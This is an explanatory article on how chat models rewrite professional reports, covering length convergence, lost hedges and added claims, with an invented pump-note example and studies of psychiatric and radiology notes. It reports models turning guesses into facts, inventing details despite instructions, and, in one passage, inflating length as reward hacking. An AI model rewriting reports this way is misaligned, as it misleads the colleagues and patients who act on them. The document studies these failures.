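# How large language models rewrite professional reports, and how to measure drift from the source

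## What it means to rewrite a professional report

A professional report is a written account of what its author saw, did and concluded in the course of work. Examples include a nurse's clinical note, a plant operator's incident report, a radiologist's description of a scan and a social worker's case note. Colleagues who were not there act on it when they order a part, change a dose, visit a family or pay a claim. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) draws on 63 notes from psychiatric outpatient units in Germany, the shortest of them nine words long. Psychiatrists wrote these notes for themselves, the rest of the treatment team and the hospital's reimbursement claims, not for the patient.

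The small words in a professional report matter, even though the writing often looks careless. A report usually records both what happened and how its author came to know it, such as who told them, how far away they were when they looked, and how sure they were. A reader deciding whether to take a machine apart needs both about equally.

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A chat model has had further training to answer requests. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people now use such models, most often for help with writing. When a professional pastes a report into a chat model and asks for a better version, the *source* is the report as its human author wrote it. A *rewrite* is a new version of the source meant to keep its content, though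 the wording may change.

### Rewriting and the tasks next to it

Studies of AI editing group several jobs under one name, and each job permits different changes. Summarising requires omissions. Simplifying for lay readers permits new vocabulary and some explanation. Correcting permits only repairs to spelling and grammar. *Drafting* means writing a report from records, notes or recordings when there is no finished human report to preserve. A drafted discharge letter has no earlier version to compare it with, so anyone checking whether it is right about the patient has to go back to the recording or the chart.

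Most benchmarks don't define rewriting strictly. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a benchmark for Russian-speaking models, defines rephrasing as paraphrase that preserves the main idea, and style transfer as doing so in a given style. Some styles require new meanings, such as when the task is to turn love poetry into satire. Preserving the main idea is a reasonable standard for a story but much too loose for an incident report, because a rewrite can keep the main idea and still drop the pressure reading, the witness's name and the word "probably".

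Researchers disagree about how much a correction should change. Minimal-edit correction changes only what a sentence needs to become grammatical, while fluency-edit correction also rewrites sentences that are grammatical but awkward. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that researchers recognised early that language models overcorrect, and that the wording of the request alone can move a model from one kind of correction to the other. The instruction "fix this note" is therefore ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which kind is wanted.

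Models also do not always limit themselves to the kind of edit requested. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with five kinds of instruction: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar only, completion of an unfinished text, and expansion. Large changes are expected for completion, which is close to drafting, and for expansion, which invites new material. But one grammar-only edit dropped the student's "perhaps" and reversed the comparison on which the conclusion rested, so that the benefits now outweighed the drawbacks. That reversal goes beyond correcting grammar, although the prompts also contained an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about content.

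A request to simplify a report can contain conflicting demands. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, to rewrite psychiatrists' notes in empathetic language that patients could read. Their prompt also required that the result "contain only patient information that is explicitly stated". These demands conflict when a note consists of fragments such as "supportive conversation", which provide very little stated information for an empathetic paragraph. Some errors in such a study therefore come from simplification, and a plain request for a rewrite might not cause them.

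OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on which changes their chat models should make to a user's text. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, tells a model that is asked to transform a text to leave alone everything the user did not ask it to change. If the model detects a problem in an interactive chat, it may alert the user. In the example given, a user asks only for type annotations on code that probably contains a bug, and the right answer adds the annotations and mentions the bug without fixing it. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, treats substantive edits to the content as too liberal a reading of a request to improve an essay's flow. Both documents state intentions, but they are still a useful standard because a rewrite that turns a guess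 into a finding breaks the developers' own rule.

### How a chat model produces a rewrite

A human copy editor marks changes on a page and leaves the rest as it was. A chat model ordinarily generates its whole answer anew, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the request and the source text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. One token is selected and appended, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser* that language models "write text once, left to right".

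When a language model rewrites a report, it generates even the unchanged sentences again, so the procedure doesn't guarantee an exact copy. If the time 14:10 appears in both versions, it is because the model produced those tokens as the most likely continuation at that point. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this work is repetition, using 154 edits to short documents, including meeting notes, and 328 bug fixes in code. Depending on the test set, 74 to 98 percent of the correct output lay in whole lines that a program could have copied directly from the input. Regenerating those lines takes time and, as Liu points out, allows the model to change text that the edit should have left fixed. If a model reproduced each token correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a 500-token passage would come out identical about 61 percent of the time. Real errors are not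 independent, and a good model copying under clear instructions may do far better.

Full regeneration is common enough that OpenAI's developer documentation, *Predicted Outputs*, describes a feature for speeding it up and gives "regenerating a text or code file with minor modifications" as the usual case. However, OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes an early version of a writing window beside the chat, for which the company trained GPT-4o to make targeted edits when the user highlighted a passage and to favour rewriting the whole text otherwise.

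Researchers are also building models that edit in place. A model can output a patch, which contains a short search string to locate the passage and the text to replace it. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) notes that such strings become ambiguous when the same words occur twice, and proposes that the model point directly to positions in the earlier text. Diab's experimental model inserts, moves and deletes with a cursor. It beat a rewriting model of the same size on a standard editing test, though the rewriting model corrected grammar better. In Liu's method, the model lists the line numbers to copy and writes out only the new parts. This keeps the copied lines intact, but wrong line numbers can introduce errors into the document. When Liu shifted the line numbers at random by at most one, the share of exactly correct documents fell from 100 to about 15 percent.

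Regenerating a text makes unrequested change possible, but how much occurs depends on the model. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this on code with planted bugs, so the smallest sufficient repair was known. Asked simply to fix the bug, many strong models did so but also changed much else. In one setting, GPT-5.5 fixed 82 percent of the programs but did over four times as much surplus editing as Claude Opus 4.7, which combined high correctness with small edits. These results may not carry over to prose, and both models have successors. Still, the comparison shows that a model can regenerate a whole text without changing all of it.

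The changes probably tend in one direction partly because of how chat models learn which answers are good. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chat model towards answers that score well. Raters can see at a glance that a text is fluent and complete, but they would have to read it against the source to see that it has lost a "probably". *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that longer and more confident answers may win votes even when their information is no better.

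There is firmer evidence that reward models favour confident answers than that they favour long ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models with answers that differed only in whether they used "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in picking them by 22.6 percent on average. The results on length were mixed. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that preference, penalised them, so it would be wrong to say that training simply makes language models long-winded.

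Correcting one preference can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty produced neither of these side effects. The experiments tested question answering, so applying the result to report rewriting is an inference. That inference is consistent with *Voice Under Revision* (2026), in which three models from different providers revised 300 personal narratives and moved the text in the same direction on all 13 measures of style. Shared preferences acquired in preference training would produce that pattern, but other things the models have in common might too.

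### The pump note

An invented example shows the kinds of change side by side. An operator at an industrial plant leaves this note at the end of a shift, in 26 words ("tripped" means that the pump shut itself off):

> 14:10 pump P-2 tripped. Op J thinks prob seal. Press abt 6 bar, no leak seen from walkway. Restarted 14:25, ran ok. Ck bearing nxt shift?

A chat model, asked to make the note clear and professional, returns 47 words:

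> At 14:10, pump P-2 tripped because of a seal failure. The pressure was 6 bar and there was no leak. The pump was restarted at 14:25 and ran normally. The bearing should be checked on the next shift. The incident shows the importance of regular seal maintenance.

The growth in length is the easiest change to measure. The *length ratio*, words in the rewrite divided by words in the source, is 47/26, or about 1.8. The closing sentence accounts for nine of the extra words. Most of the rest are articles, verbs and connecting words that turn fragments into sentences, which need not change the meaning. For example, "Operator J thinks the seal was probably the cause" has the same meaning in nine words as the source has in five.

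The model has also cleaned the note. *Noise* is any feature of a source that does not help a given use of it, usually typing errors. "Ck" and "nxt" are noise to someone planning the next shift's work, but evidence to an investigator who wants to know whether the operator wrote in a hurry. Of the six clipped words in the source, the rewrite spells out three: "Press", "Ck" and "nxt". It drops the other three, along with the qualifications they belonged to. "Op" identified the operator as a witness, "prob" expressed doubt, and "abt" marked an approximation.

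Describing that loss precisely requires a unit smaller than the sentence. A *claim* is one statement that a reader can check on its own, together with its qualifiers (who says so, how sure they are, and how exact the figure is). "Op J thinks prob seal" is a claim about what operator J believes, and a reader could confirm it by asking J, even if the seal turned out to be sound. The rewrite drops the attribution to J and states the seal failure as a fact about the pump, which only an inspection could confirm. An *omission* is a claim in the source that is missing from the rewrite, as J's opinion is here.

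A *certainty shift* is a change in how sure a claim sounds while its subject matter stays the same. The rewritten note has several. "Prob seal" becomes "because of a seal failure", and "abt 6 bar" becomes "6 bar". The subtlest is "There was no leak". The operator looked from the walkway and saw no leak, but there could still have been a slow drip on the far side of the casing. The rewrite rules this out, so a fitter who reads it has no reason to walk round and check.

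The question mark in "Ck bearing nxt shift?" may indicate a suggestion, a request for someone else's view, or a reminder the author was unsure about. It also suggests that the operator had not settled on the seal. The rewrite turns the question into an instruction, which gives the next shift a task that nobody assigned.

The lesson about regular seal maintenance is an *addition*, a claim in the rewrite that the source neither states nor implies. A source implies a claim only if the claim follows from what is written. In one of the psychiatric notes, the source mentioned only that the patient's family doctor was going on vacation, and the rewrite added that this "may impact their ongoing care". Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues grant that the psychiatrist may have been thinking exactly that, but they count the remark as an error because it does not follow from what the psychiatrist wrote.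 The seal lesson is an error for the same reason, however sensible the advice is.

Some changes are harder to judge. "Ran ok" became "ran normally", which most readers would accept, though an engineer might take "normally" to mean that somebody had checked the readings against their usual values. Anyone who scores the pump note claim by claim has to decide whether this counts as a change of meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with claims from academic texts, which models had polished under instructions to preserve the meaning. The human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

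*Drift* is the total difference in content between a source and its rewrite, after one rewrite or many. Growth and cleaning do not count as drift if the rewrite keeps every claim and its qualifiers. The missing witness, the firmer cause, the exact pressure, the excluded leak, the new instruction and the lesson all count as drift. If a supervisor later pastes the 47-word version into a chat model for more polishing, the model's input will not include operator J or "prob", and nothing in the text would lead the model to restore them.

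## Why some reports get longer and others shorter

The rewrite of the pump note is 1.8 times as long as its source. The same model might well shorten a long inspection report if given the same request. Studies of AI rewriting differ on whether models lengthen or shorten text, but source length explains much of the difference. Models often lengthen short sources and shorten long ones. This pattern is called *convergence* because the rewrites are closer together in length than the sources were.

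The length ratio depends on the unit of length. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues found that their rewritten psychiatric notes were 42 percent longer than the sources in characters, 39 percent longer in words and 30 percent longer in tokens. A text can even shrink in one unit and grow in another. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 496 news articles rewritten by GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from July 2026. The rewrites had 2.7 percent fewer words, but the words were 6 percent longer, so the articles grew by about 3 percent in letters. The ratios below are in words unless otherwise stated.

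### A model of length

A simple formula describes convergence:

L_out = a × L_in^b

In the equation L_out = a × L_in^b, L_in is the number of words in the source, L_out is the number in the rewrite, and a and b are constants estimated from data. If b is 1, every source changes length by the same proportion. If b is 0, every rewrite has the same length, a, however long its source was. If b is between 0 and 1, lengths converge, because the ratio of rewrite length to source length, a × L_in^(b−1), falls as the source gets longer. The break-even length, at which a rewrite is as long as its source, is a^(1/(1−b)).

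If a model turns a 50-word note into 90 words and a 400-word report into 300, the formula rewrite length = a × (source length)^b gives two equations. Dividing one by the other removes a and gives b = ln(300/90) / ln(400/50), or about 0.58. Substituting b into either equation gives a ≈ 9.3. The break-even length, at which the rewrite is as long as the source, is then about 200 words. With these values, a 100-word source would grow to about 134 words and an 800-word source would shrink to about 450. Doubling the source length makes the rewrite only about 1.5 times as long.

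The same two documents show why an average length ratio can mislead. Their ratios of 1.8 and 0.75 average to 1.28, an average increase of 28 percent, yet the total number of words fell 13 percent, from 450 to 390. A single percentage for a mixed batch of reports depends on how many short and long ones the batch contained, as well as on what the model did to them.

A curve of this kind always fits two points exactly, so two points can't show how much real reports scatter around it. Readers can estimate b for their own reports by having the model rewrite a batch of sources of varied length with the same prompt, then fitting a straight line to the logarithm of rewrite length against the logarithm of source length. The slope of that line is the estimate of b.

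### Reports before and after rewriting

In *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow*, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) asked ChatGPT, within weeks of its release, to explain three invented radiology reports "to a child using simple language". They ran each report 15 times. The knee report grew from 222 words to a median of 414, the head report from 117 to 150, and the cancer follow-up report from 241 to 249.

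The knee and cancer reports were almost equally long, but their median rewrite lengths differed by 165 words, so source length explains only part of the result. Repeated rewrites of the cancer report alone ranged from 111 to 386 words, so a single rewrite per source is a poor guide to the usual ratio of rewrite length to source length, at least for that early model.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Radiology Reports into Plain Language Using ChatGPT and GPT-4*, used real reports and a plainer request, asking for a translation "into plain language that is easy to understand". ChatGPT shortened 53 of 62 chest CT reports, and the overall reduction was 26.7 percent. One diagnostic category, 1S, grew by 13.3 percent, but it contained only two reports, so the increase may be chance. Source length can't explain it, because those two reports averaged 244 words, while the 15 reports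 in category 1 averaged 240 and shrank to 191.

The 76 brain MRI reports in the same study fit the convergence formula better:

- Reports without metastases went from 159 words on average to 162.
- Reports of a stable condition went from 228 to 198.
- Reports of a worsening condition went from 345 to 227.

Fitting the formula to the shortest and longest groups gives a b of about 0.44 and a break-even length of about 165 words. The formula then predicts 190 words for the middle group, close to the 198 that Lyu and colleagues counted. Three group averages are weak evidence for a curve, but all three are consistent with it.

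Lyu and colleagues also describe how ChatGPT tended to merge normal findings and explain technical terms. One report listed six normal findings under separate headings for the pleura, heart, coronary arteries and lymph nodes, and the rewrite covered them in a single sentence. An eight-word entry about a 1 mm granuloma grew to 28 words because the rewrite added what a granuloma is and that it is usually harmless. A report full of normal findings therefore has more room to shrink than one full of unfamiliar abnormal findings. This may be why the knee and cancer reports changed so differently in length. The cancer report listed healthy organs and open veins, which a model can merge, while the knee report described small injuries in terms that a child would need explained. Jeblick and colleagues did not test this explanation.

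Lengths also converge outside medicine. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked openly available models to improve written arguments. Average length fell by 5 to 37 percent in collections of student essays but rose by 40 percent in Microtexts, a collection of very short arguments. Huber and Niklaus think the models were adding detail to texts that were too brief.

Their sentence counts suggest that the longer texts shrank because the models merged sentences. Llama 3.1, the model they examined most closely, merged sentences between three and eight times per essay on average, but only about once in every two Microtexts, which have few sentences to merge. Across the models, merging became more frequent as texts got longer, with a correlation of 0.64.

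Huber and Niklaus report no "length bias" and a correlation of 0.84 between the lengths of sources and rewrites. Neither result counts against convergence. They use "length bias" to mean a preference for texts of certain lengths, which would show up as fewer changes to those texts. A high correlation means only that longer sources tend to have longer rewrites, which is also true of the invented 50-word and 400-word documents, even though their lengths clearly converged.

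### Estimating convergence from published averages

Few studies publish a slope. Many do publish the mean and standard deviation (SD) of their word counts, and these are enough to put a limit on it. The SD measures how widely the lengths spread around their mean. For a straight line that predicts rewrite length from source length,

slope = r × SD_out / SD_in

where r is the correlation between the two lengths. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the slope cannot exceed SD_out / SD_in.

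Khazanchi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the ability of large language models*, had GPT-4 translate 93 spine reports into plain language. The mean length changed little, from 412 words to 400, but the standard deviation fell from 172.6 words to 72.7. The slope of rewrite length against original length is therefore at most 0.42, so two reports that differed by 100 words had rewrites that differed by at most 42 words on average.

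The regression line has to pass through the two means. Even at the steepest slope the figures allow, it predicts that a 240-word report will grow to about 327 words and a 585-word report will shrink to about 472. If the true slope is flatter, both changes are larger.

The psychiatric notes grew by 39 percent on average, and the SD of their lengths rose from 47.7 to 59.3 words. The slope can therefore be at most 1.24, which is too high a limit to be informative. When a whole set of texts grows, its spread in words usually grows too, even if the lengths vary less relative to their average.

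Dividing each SD by the corresponding mean works better for such data. This relative spread is roughly the SD of the logarithms of the lengths, so the ratio of the two relative spreads is a rough upper limit on b. For the psychiatric notes, the relative spread fell from 0.55 to 0.49, giving a limit of about 0.9. The best guess is mild convergence, but in a sample of 63 notes the difference could be due to chance.

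The same method gives a clearer result for very short radiology reports. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* compared three models on 60 reports averaging 56 words. The rewrites averaged 269 words with GPT-4o, 244 with Llama-3-70b and 275 with Mixtral-8x22B. The standard deviation rose as well, from 20 words to between 31 and 49, but the relative spread fell by half or more. The limit on b is about 0.5 for GPT-4o and Mixtral and lower for Llama.

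Dental reports of moderate length grew too. *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* describes GPT-4 rewrites of 100 reports. The average length rose from 201 words to 303, according to the review *Artificial intelligence applications in automated dental report generation*. Another AI system had written the original reports, so they are not sources in the strict sense.

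The table lists these studies in order of source length. The last two columns are calculated from the published means and SDs, and values of 1 or more in those columns are uninformative.

| Texts and model | Source words, mean (SD) | Rewrite words, mean (SD) | Length ratio | Limit on slope | Rough limit on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short radiology reports, GPT-4o (*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*) | 56 (20) | 269 (49) | 4.80 | 2.45 | 0.51 |
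| Psychiatric notes, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues) | 88 (48) | 122 (59) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Dental reports, GPT-4 (*Artificial intelligence applications in automated dental report generation*) | 201 (37) | 303 (43) | 1.51 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Brain MRI reports, ChatGPT (Lyu and colleagues) | 257 (89) | 203 (48) | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Chest CT reports, ChatGPT (Lyu and colleagues) | 281 (57) | 206 (54) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
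| Spine reports, GPT-4 (Khazanchi and colleagues) | 412 (173) | 400 (73) | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| News articles, GPT-5.6 Terra (Cekini and colleagues) | 511 (115) | 496 (109) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Texts got longer in the three sets that averaged about 200 words or less, and shorter in the four sets with higher averages. This comparison mixes models, prompts and kinds of text, so it is weaker evidence of convergence than figures from within a single study.

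The news articles are the important counterexample, because GPT-5.6 Terra kept long articles long and short ones short. The slope's upper limit of 0.95 would still allow a much flatter slope, but the change in length had an SD of only 4.5 percentage points across articles, so the true slope must be close to the limit. GPT-5.6 Terra is also by far the newest model in the table. The radiology studies mostly concern older models from one developer. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of the field up to November 2025, found that 35 of 38 studies had used OpenAI's GPT models.

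### Drafted hospital summaries

Length varies least when models draft reports. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. The physicians' summaries averaged 204 words (SD 114) and ranged from 40 to 966. GPT-4o's averaged 124 words (SD 19) and ranged from 68 to 176.

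*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in 100 admissions in New York. Physicians' summaries averaged 226 words (SD 135), and those from a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 282 (SD 31).

These figures are weaker evidence about rewriting than they appear. The models wrote from the patients' notes without access to the physicians' summaries, so comparing the two sets of lengths doesn't show how much a model lengthens or shortens a text it rewrites. The physicians' summaries also came from many authors with different habits. One model with one prompt is closer to a single author, and a single physician's summaries might vary less in length than a whole hospital's. In New York, the researchers also included only stays of four to eight days, and the tool had a setting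 for preferred length.

Still, the two studies show that a model with a fixed prompt can produce summaries within a narrow range of lengths, even when the patients and their histories vary. The range also depends on more than the model. Both tools came from the same vendor, Epic, and used OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, but the New York summaries were more than twice as long as the Dutch ones.

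### Explanations for convergence

Preference training is a well-documented cause of long answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats extra length as a leading example of *reward hacking*, which means raising a reward model's score without improving the answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier work in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had brought to chat models.

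*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that a standard training method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens while still raising the model's score on a chat test from 77 to 93. So the growth is avoidable, and developers have been working to avoid it.

Not all reward models still favour length. Fein and colleagues found mixed results. On mathematics problems, one of the newer models they tested scored the right answer above a wrong one 81 percent of the time when the right answer was concise, and 56 percent of the time when it was wordy.

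A preference for long answers can explain why the short reports grew, but not why the long ones shrank. Models may tend to write a few hundred words whatever the input, which would lengthen a 56-word report and shorten a 600-word one. There is some evidence for this in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), where models that commented on images without a word limit averaged between 240 and 397 words, while people averaged 54.

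The conventions of the target genre could produce the same result. An explanation for a patient, a scientific abstract and a discharge summary each have a customary length, and a model trained on many of them may reproduce it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite abstracts of machine learning papers under a guideline that asked for 150 to 200 words. Because the guideline stated the customary length, we can't tell from those rewrites what length the model had learned to give abstracts.

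People also write to more similar lengths when they follow a common standard. In the New York study, residents had three minutes to edit each summary towards a written definition of quality that included completeness and concision. The standard deviation in the length of the physicians' summaries fell from 135 words to 95. Genre may also help explain why the news articles kept their length, since the rewrites were news articles too and did not have to suit a new audience.

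Output limits explain very little of the change in length for reports this short. Most systems stop generating after a set number of tokens, which could cut off long rewrites and make the lengths look more alike. In the psychiatric study, the limit was 512 tokens, while the rewrites averaged 162 and the longest source had 300. The limits in the dental and Dutch studies were 1,500 and 4,096 tokens, both far above the typical output. A limit matters more for documents of many thousands of words, or when a researcher sets it very low.

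The prompt probably has the largest effect. Khazanchi and colleagues ran 57 of their spine reports through the same model a second time, with examples of good rewrites added to the prompt, and the average length rose from 381 words to 455.

Across studies, rewrites tended to be longer when the prompt forbade omissions. The dental prompt ended "Do not leave out any information or content", and those reports grew by half. Lyu and colleagues asked only for plain language, and brain reports of similar length to the dental ones shrank. Cekini and colleagues forbade both omissions and outside information, and the length hardly changed. None of the three studies tried a second prompt on the same texts to isolate the effect of these instructions, so some of the difference may come from the models or the material.

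On this evidence, a break-even length of about 200 words is plausible for some combinations of model and prompt, but not as a constant. Preference training probably influences how long a model's answers are by default, but the request and the kind of text can change that length considerably.

### How well models follow a length instruction

Asking for a particular length in the prompt worked only roughly in 2025. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words, in tasks ranging from answering questions to summarising. It scored each answer from 0 to 100, with a heavier penalty for falling short, so an answer 20 percent too long scored 67 and one 20 percent too short scored 37. When the target was exact, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best, o3-mini, scored 75 and missed its targets by 13 percent on average. Upper limits were much easier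 to meet, and 19 models scored above 90 on those.

Part of the difficulty was that the models miscounted their own words. Zhang and colleagues asked them to state how many words they had written. In the examples they show, models exceeded short targets while underestimating their word counts, and fell short of long targets while overestimating them. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the number it had been asked for, whatever it had written. Exceeding short targets and falling short of long ones would by itself make lengths converge. Of the 26 models, 21 did worse with long inputs, which is a concern for anyone who wants to rewrite a long report to a set length.

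Newer models are better at keeping short texts to a requested length. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B kept every critique within the requested range, while three older or smaller models did so less than half the time. Every critique that missed the range was too long.

Models given the same large word limit can write very different amounts. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) collected answers on 28 topics under several word limits. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 averaged 280. Both averages are within the limit, but only Claude's would satisfy a user who wanted about 1,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 393 words with no limit and 612 with the 1,000-word limit, so a generous limit can lengthen a text.

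Some of the latest models still overrun. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra wrote briefs of about 7,100 words without a length cap and about 2,300 with one. Claude Opus 5 still wrote about 3,700 words with a cap, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 5,200.

A length target that ignores the source can be a problem even when the model meets it exactly. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists asked ChatGPT-4 to simplify ten reports "using 50 words" each. They chose the limit so that the results would be comparable and quick for patients to read, which is reasonable for a questionnaire. But in the formula, a fixed word count sets b to zero. A report with one normal finding and a report with several suspicious ones both get 50 words, so the second has to lose more of its content.

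## Analysis and detail that the source does not contain

When a model expands a nine-word note into a paragraph, it adds claims that the author never made. The lesson about seal maintenance added to the pump note is easy to spot because it comes at the end and would suit any pump with a seal, but other additions are much harder to notice.

### Five kinds of addition

Additions differ in what the model appears to have based them on. An *explanation* gives the meaning of a term in the source. An *inference* states something that the source's facts suggest but do not establish. *Genre detail* is information that reports of the same type usually contain but this source lacks. *Evaluation or advice* is a judgment about what matters or a recommendation about what to do. An *invention* is a specific claim that no one would expect from the source's facts or the genre's conventions.

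The table shows one example of each for the pump note. The example of advice comes from the 47-word rewrite, and the other four are sentences a model might have added.

| Kind of addition | Example | Could a reader notice it without the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a term | "The pump tripped, meaning that it shut itself off." | Usually |
| Inference from stated facts | "The stoppage interrupted production." | Sometimes |
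| Detail that the genre usually contains | "Nobody was injured." | Hardly ever |
| Evaluation or advice | "The incident shows the importance of regular seal maintenance." | Often, if it is general |
| Invention | "The operator changed the filter before restarting." | Only if it clashes with something the reader knows |

The last column is an estimate because researchers who count additions normally give their reviewers the source. An explanation stands out to a reader without the source because an operator would not define "tripped" for the next shift. General advice stands out for a similar reason, but specific advice, such as "replace the seal before the next run", could easily pass for the operator's own. A reader can partly test an inference by checking whether it follows from the rest of the text. For example, a stopped pump interrupts production only if no spare takes over, and the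 note does not mention a spare. The operator might still have seen production stop, but the reader cannot tell whether they did.

Detail typical of the genre is probably the hardest addition to notice, because readers expect it and would be more likely to notice if it were missing. Models add it even when told to add nothing. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) found that open models given this instruction inserted ages and vital signs into the patient accounts they rewrote.

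A false detail can also be so ordinary that nobody would question it. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox and colleagues of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a conversation. In one simulated visit for a sore wrist, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied, which a colleague would read as a normal treatment for a sore wrist.

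### Psychiatric notes rewritten for patients

The psychiatric study by Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues closely resembles ordinary report rewriting because every rewrite started from a finished, human-written note. Nineteen psychiatrists, from residents to consultants, wrote the 63 notes in January 2024. The researchers removed identifying details, translated the notes from German into English and ran each note once through a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same month. They set the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, to zero.

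The prompt forbade unstated information, restricted judgements to those in the note, and asked for the original wording of assessments where possible. Three psychiatrists then compared the rewrites with their sources and grouped the errors into five categories. All three coded the errors for 20 randomly chosen notes, and the researchers counted these errors. Two of the categories have subtypes, which the table lists separately.

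| Error category | Example | Errors in 20 notes | Notes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical misinterpretation: psychiatric terms | "No suicidality" became a statement about suicidal thoughts only | 14 | 12 |
| Clinical misinterpretation: psychological symptoms | A patient who felt she slept became one who felt she did not | 15 | 9 |
| Attribution | A patient's trouble setting boundaries became her father's | 10 | 8 |
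| Content distortion: speculation | The family doctor's vacation "may impact" the patient's care | 55 | 19 |
| Content distortion: emotional exaggeration | "Supportive conversation" became "a compassionate conversation" | 13 | 7 |
| Abbreviation and terminology | "n3", a package size, became "three times a day" | 12 | 10 |
| Structure and syntax | A sign that self-harm had stopped read like a patient quitting a prescribed drug | 15 | 11 |

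The 20 rewrites contained 134 errors, an average of 6.7 each. Speculation accounted for 41 percent of the errors and appeared in all but one of the notes. Speculation and emotional exaggeration together made up about half. The reviewers found no omissions, which Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues attribute partly to a prompt that stressed keeping all of the note's content.

The request for empathetic language may explain much of the emotional exaggeration. For example, the model rewrote "forgot appointment, apologizes" as "expressed regret for missing a scheduled appointment". The requested tone is less likely to explain the speculation, which often appeared when the model turned bullet points into full sentences. It expanded "supportive conversation" into a sentence about addressing any concerns the patient might have had. The psychiatrist had not written this, although most supportive conversations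 do address the patient's concerns.

Some other errors are more dangerous than the speculation. A patient who reads "three times a day" on a prescription for escitalopram, an antidepressant, could take three times the intended dose. The shortened statement about suicidality is easier to overlook. Psychiatrists use the term for intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts, so the assessment in the rewrite was narrower than the one the psychiatrist had recorded.

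The counts are rough because agreement between the three psychiatrists was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual minimum of 0.67. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues present the figures as describing only these 20 notes.

A bigger limitation is the age of the model. The study came out in April 2026 but used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now nearly three years old and several generations behind. The researchers expect newer models to distort content and misattribute actions less often. The study is still good evidence of the forms that additions take in short clinical notes, but it gives little indication of how often a model from late 2026 would make them.

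### Filled blanks and invented plans

A summary needs no information beyond what is in its source. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Each model received the physician's note from each visit and was asked to write a discharge summary. The prompt ended: "Do not include any additional information not present in the note."

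Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary for *hallucinations*, meaning content that a model produces without support. They counted an unsupported claim as a hallucination only if the note also lacked the correct information, and they put statements that contradicted the note in a separate category. At least one hallucination appeared in 64 percent of the GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries and 42 percent of the GPT-4 summaries.

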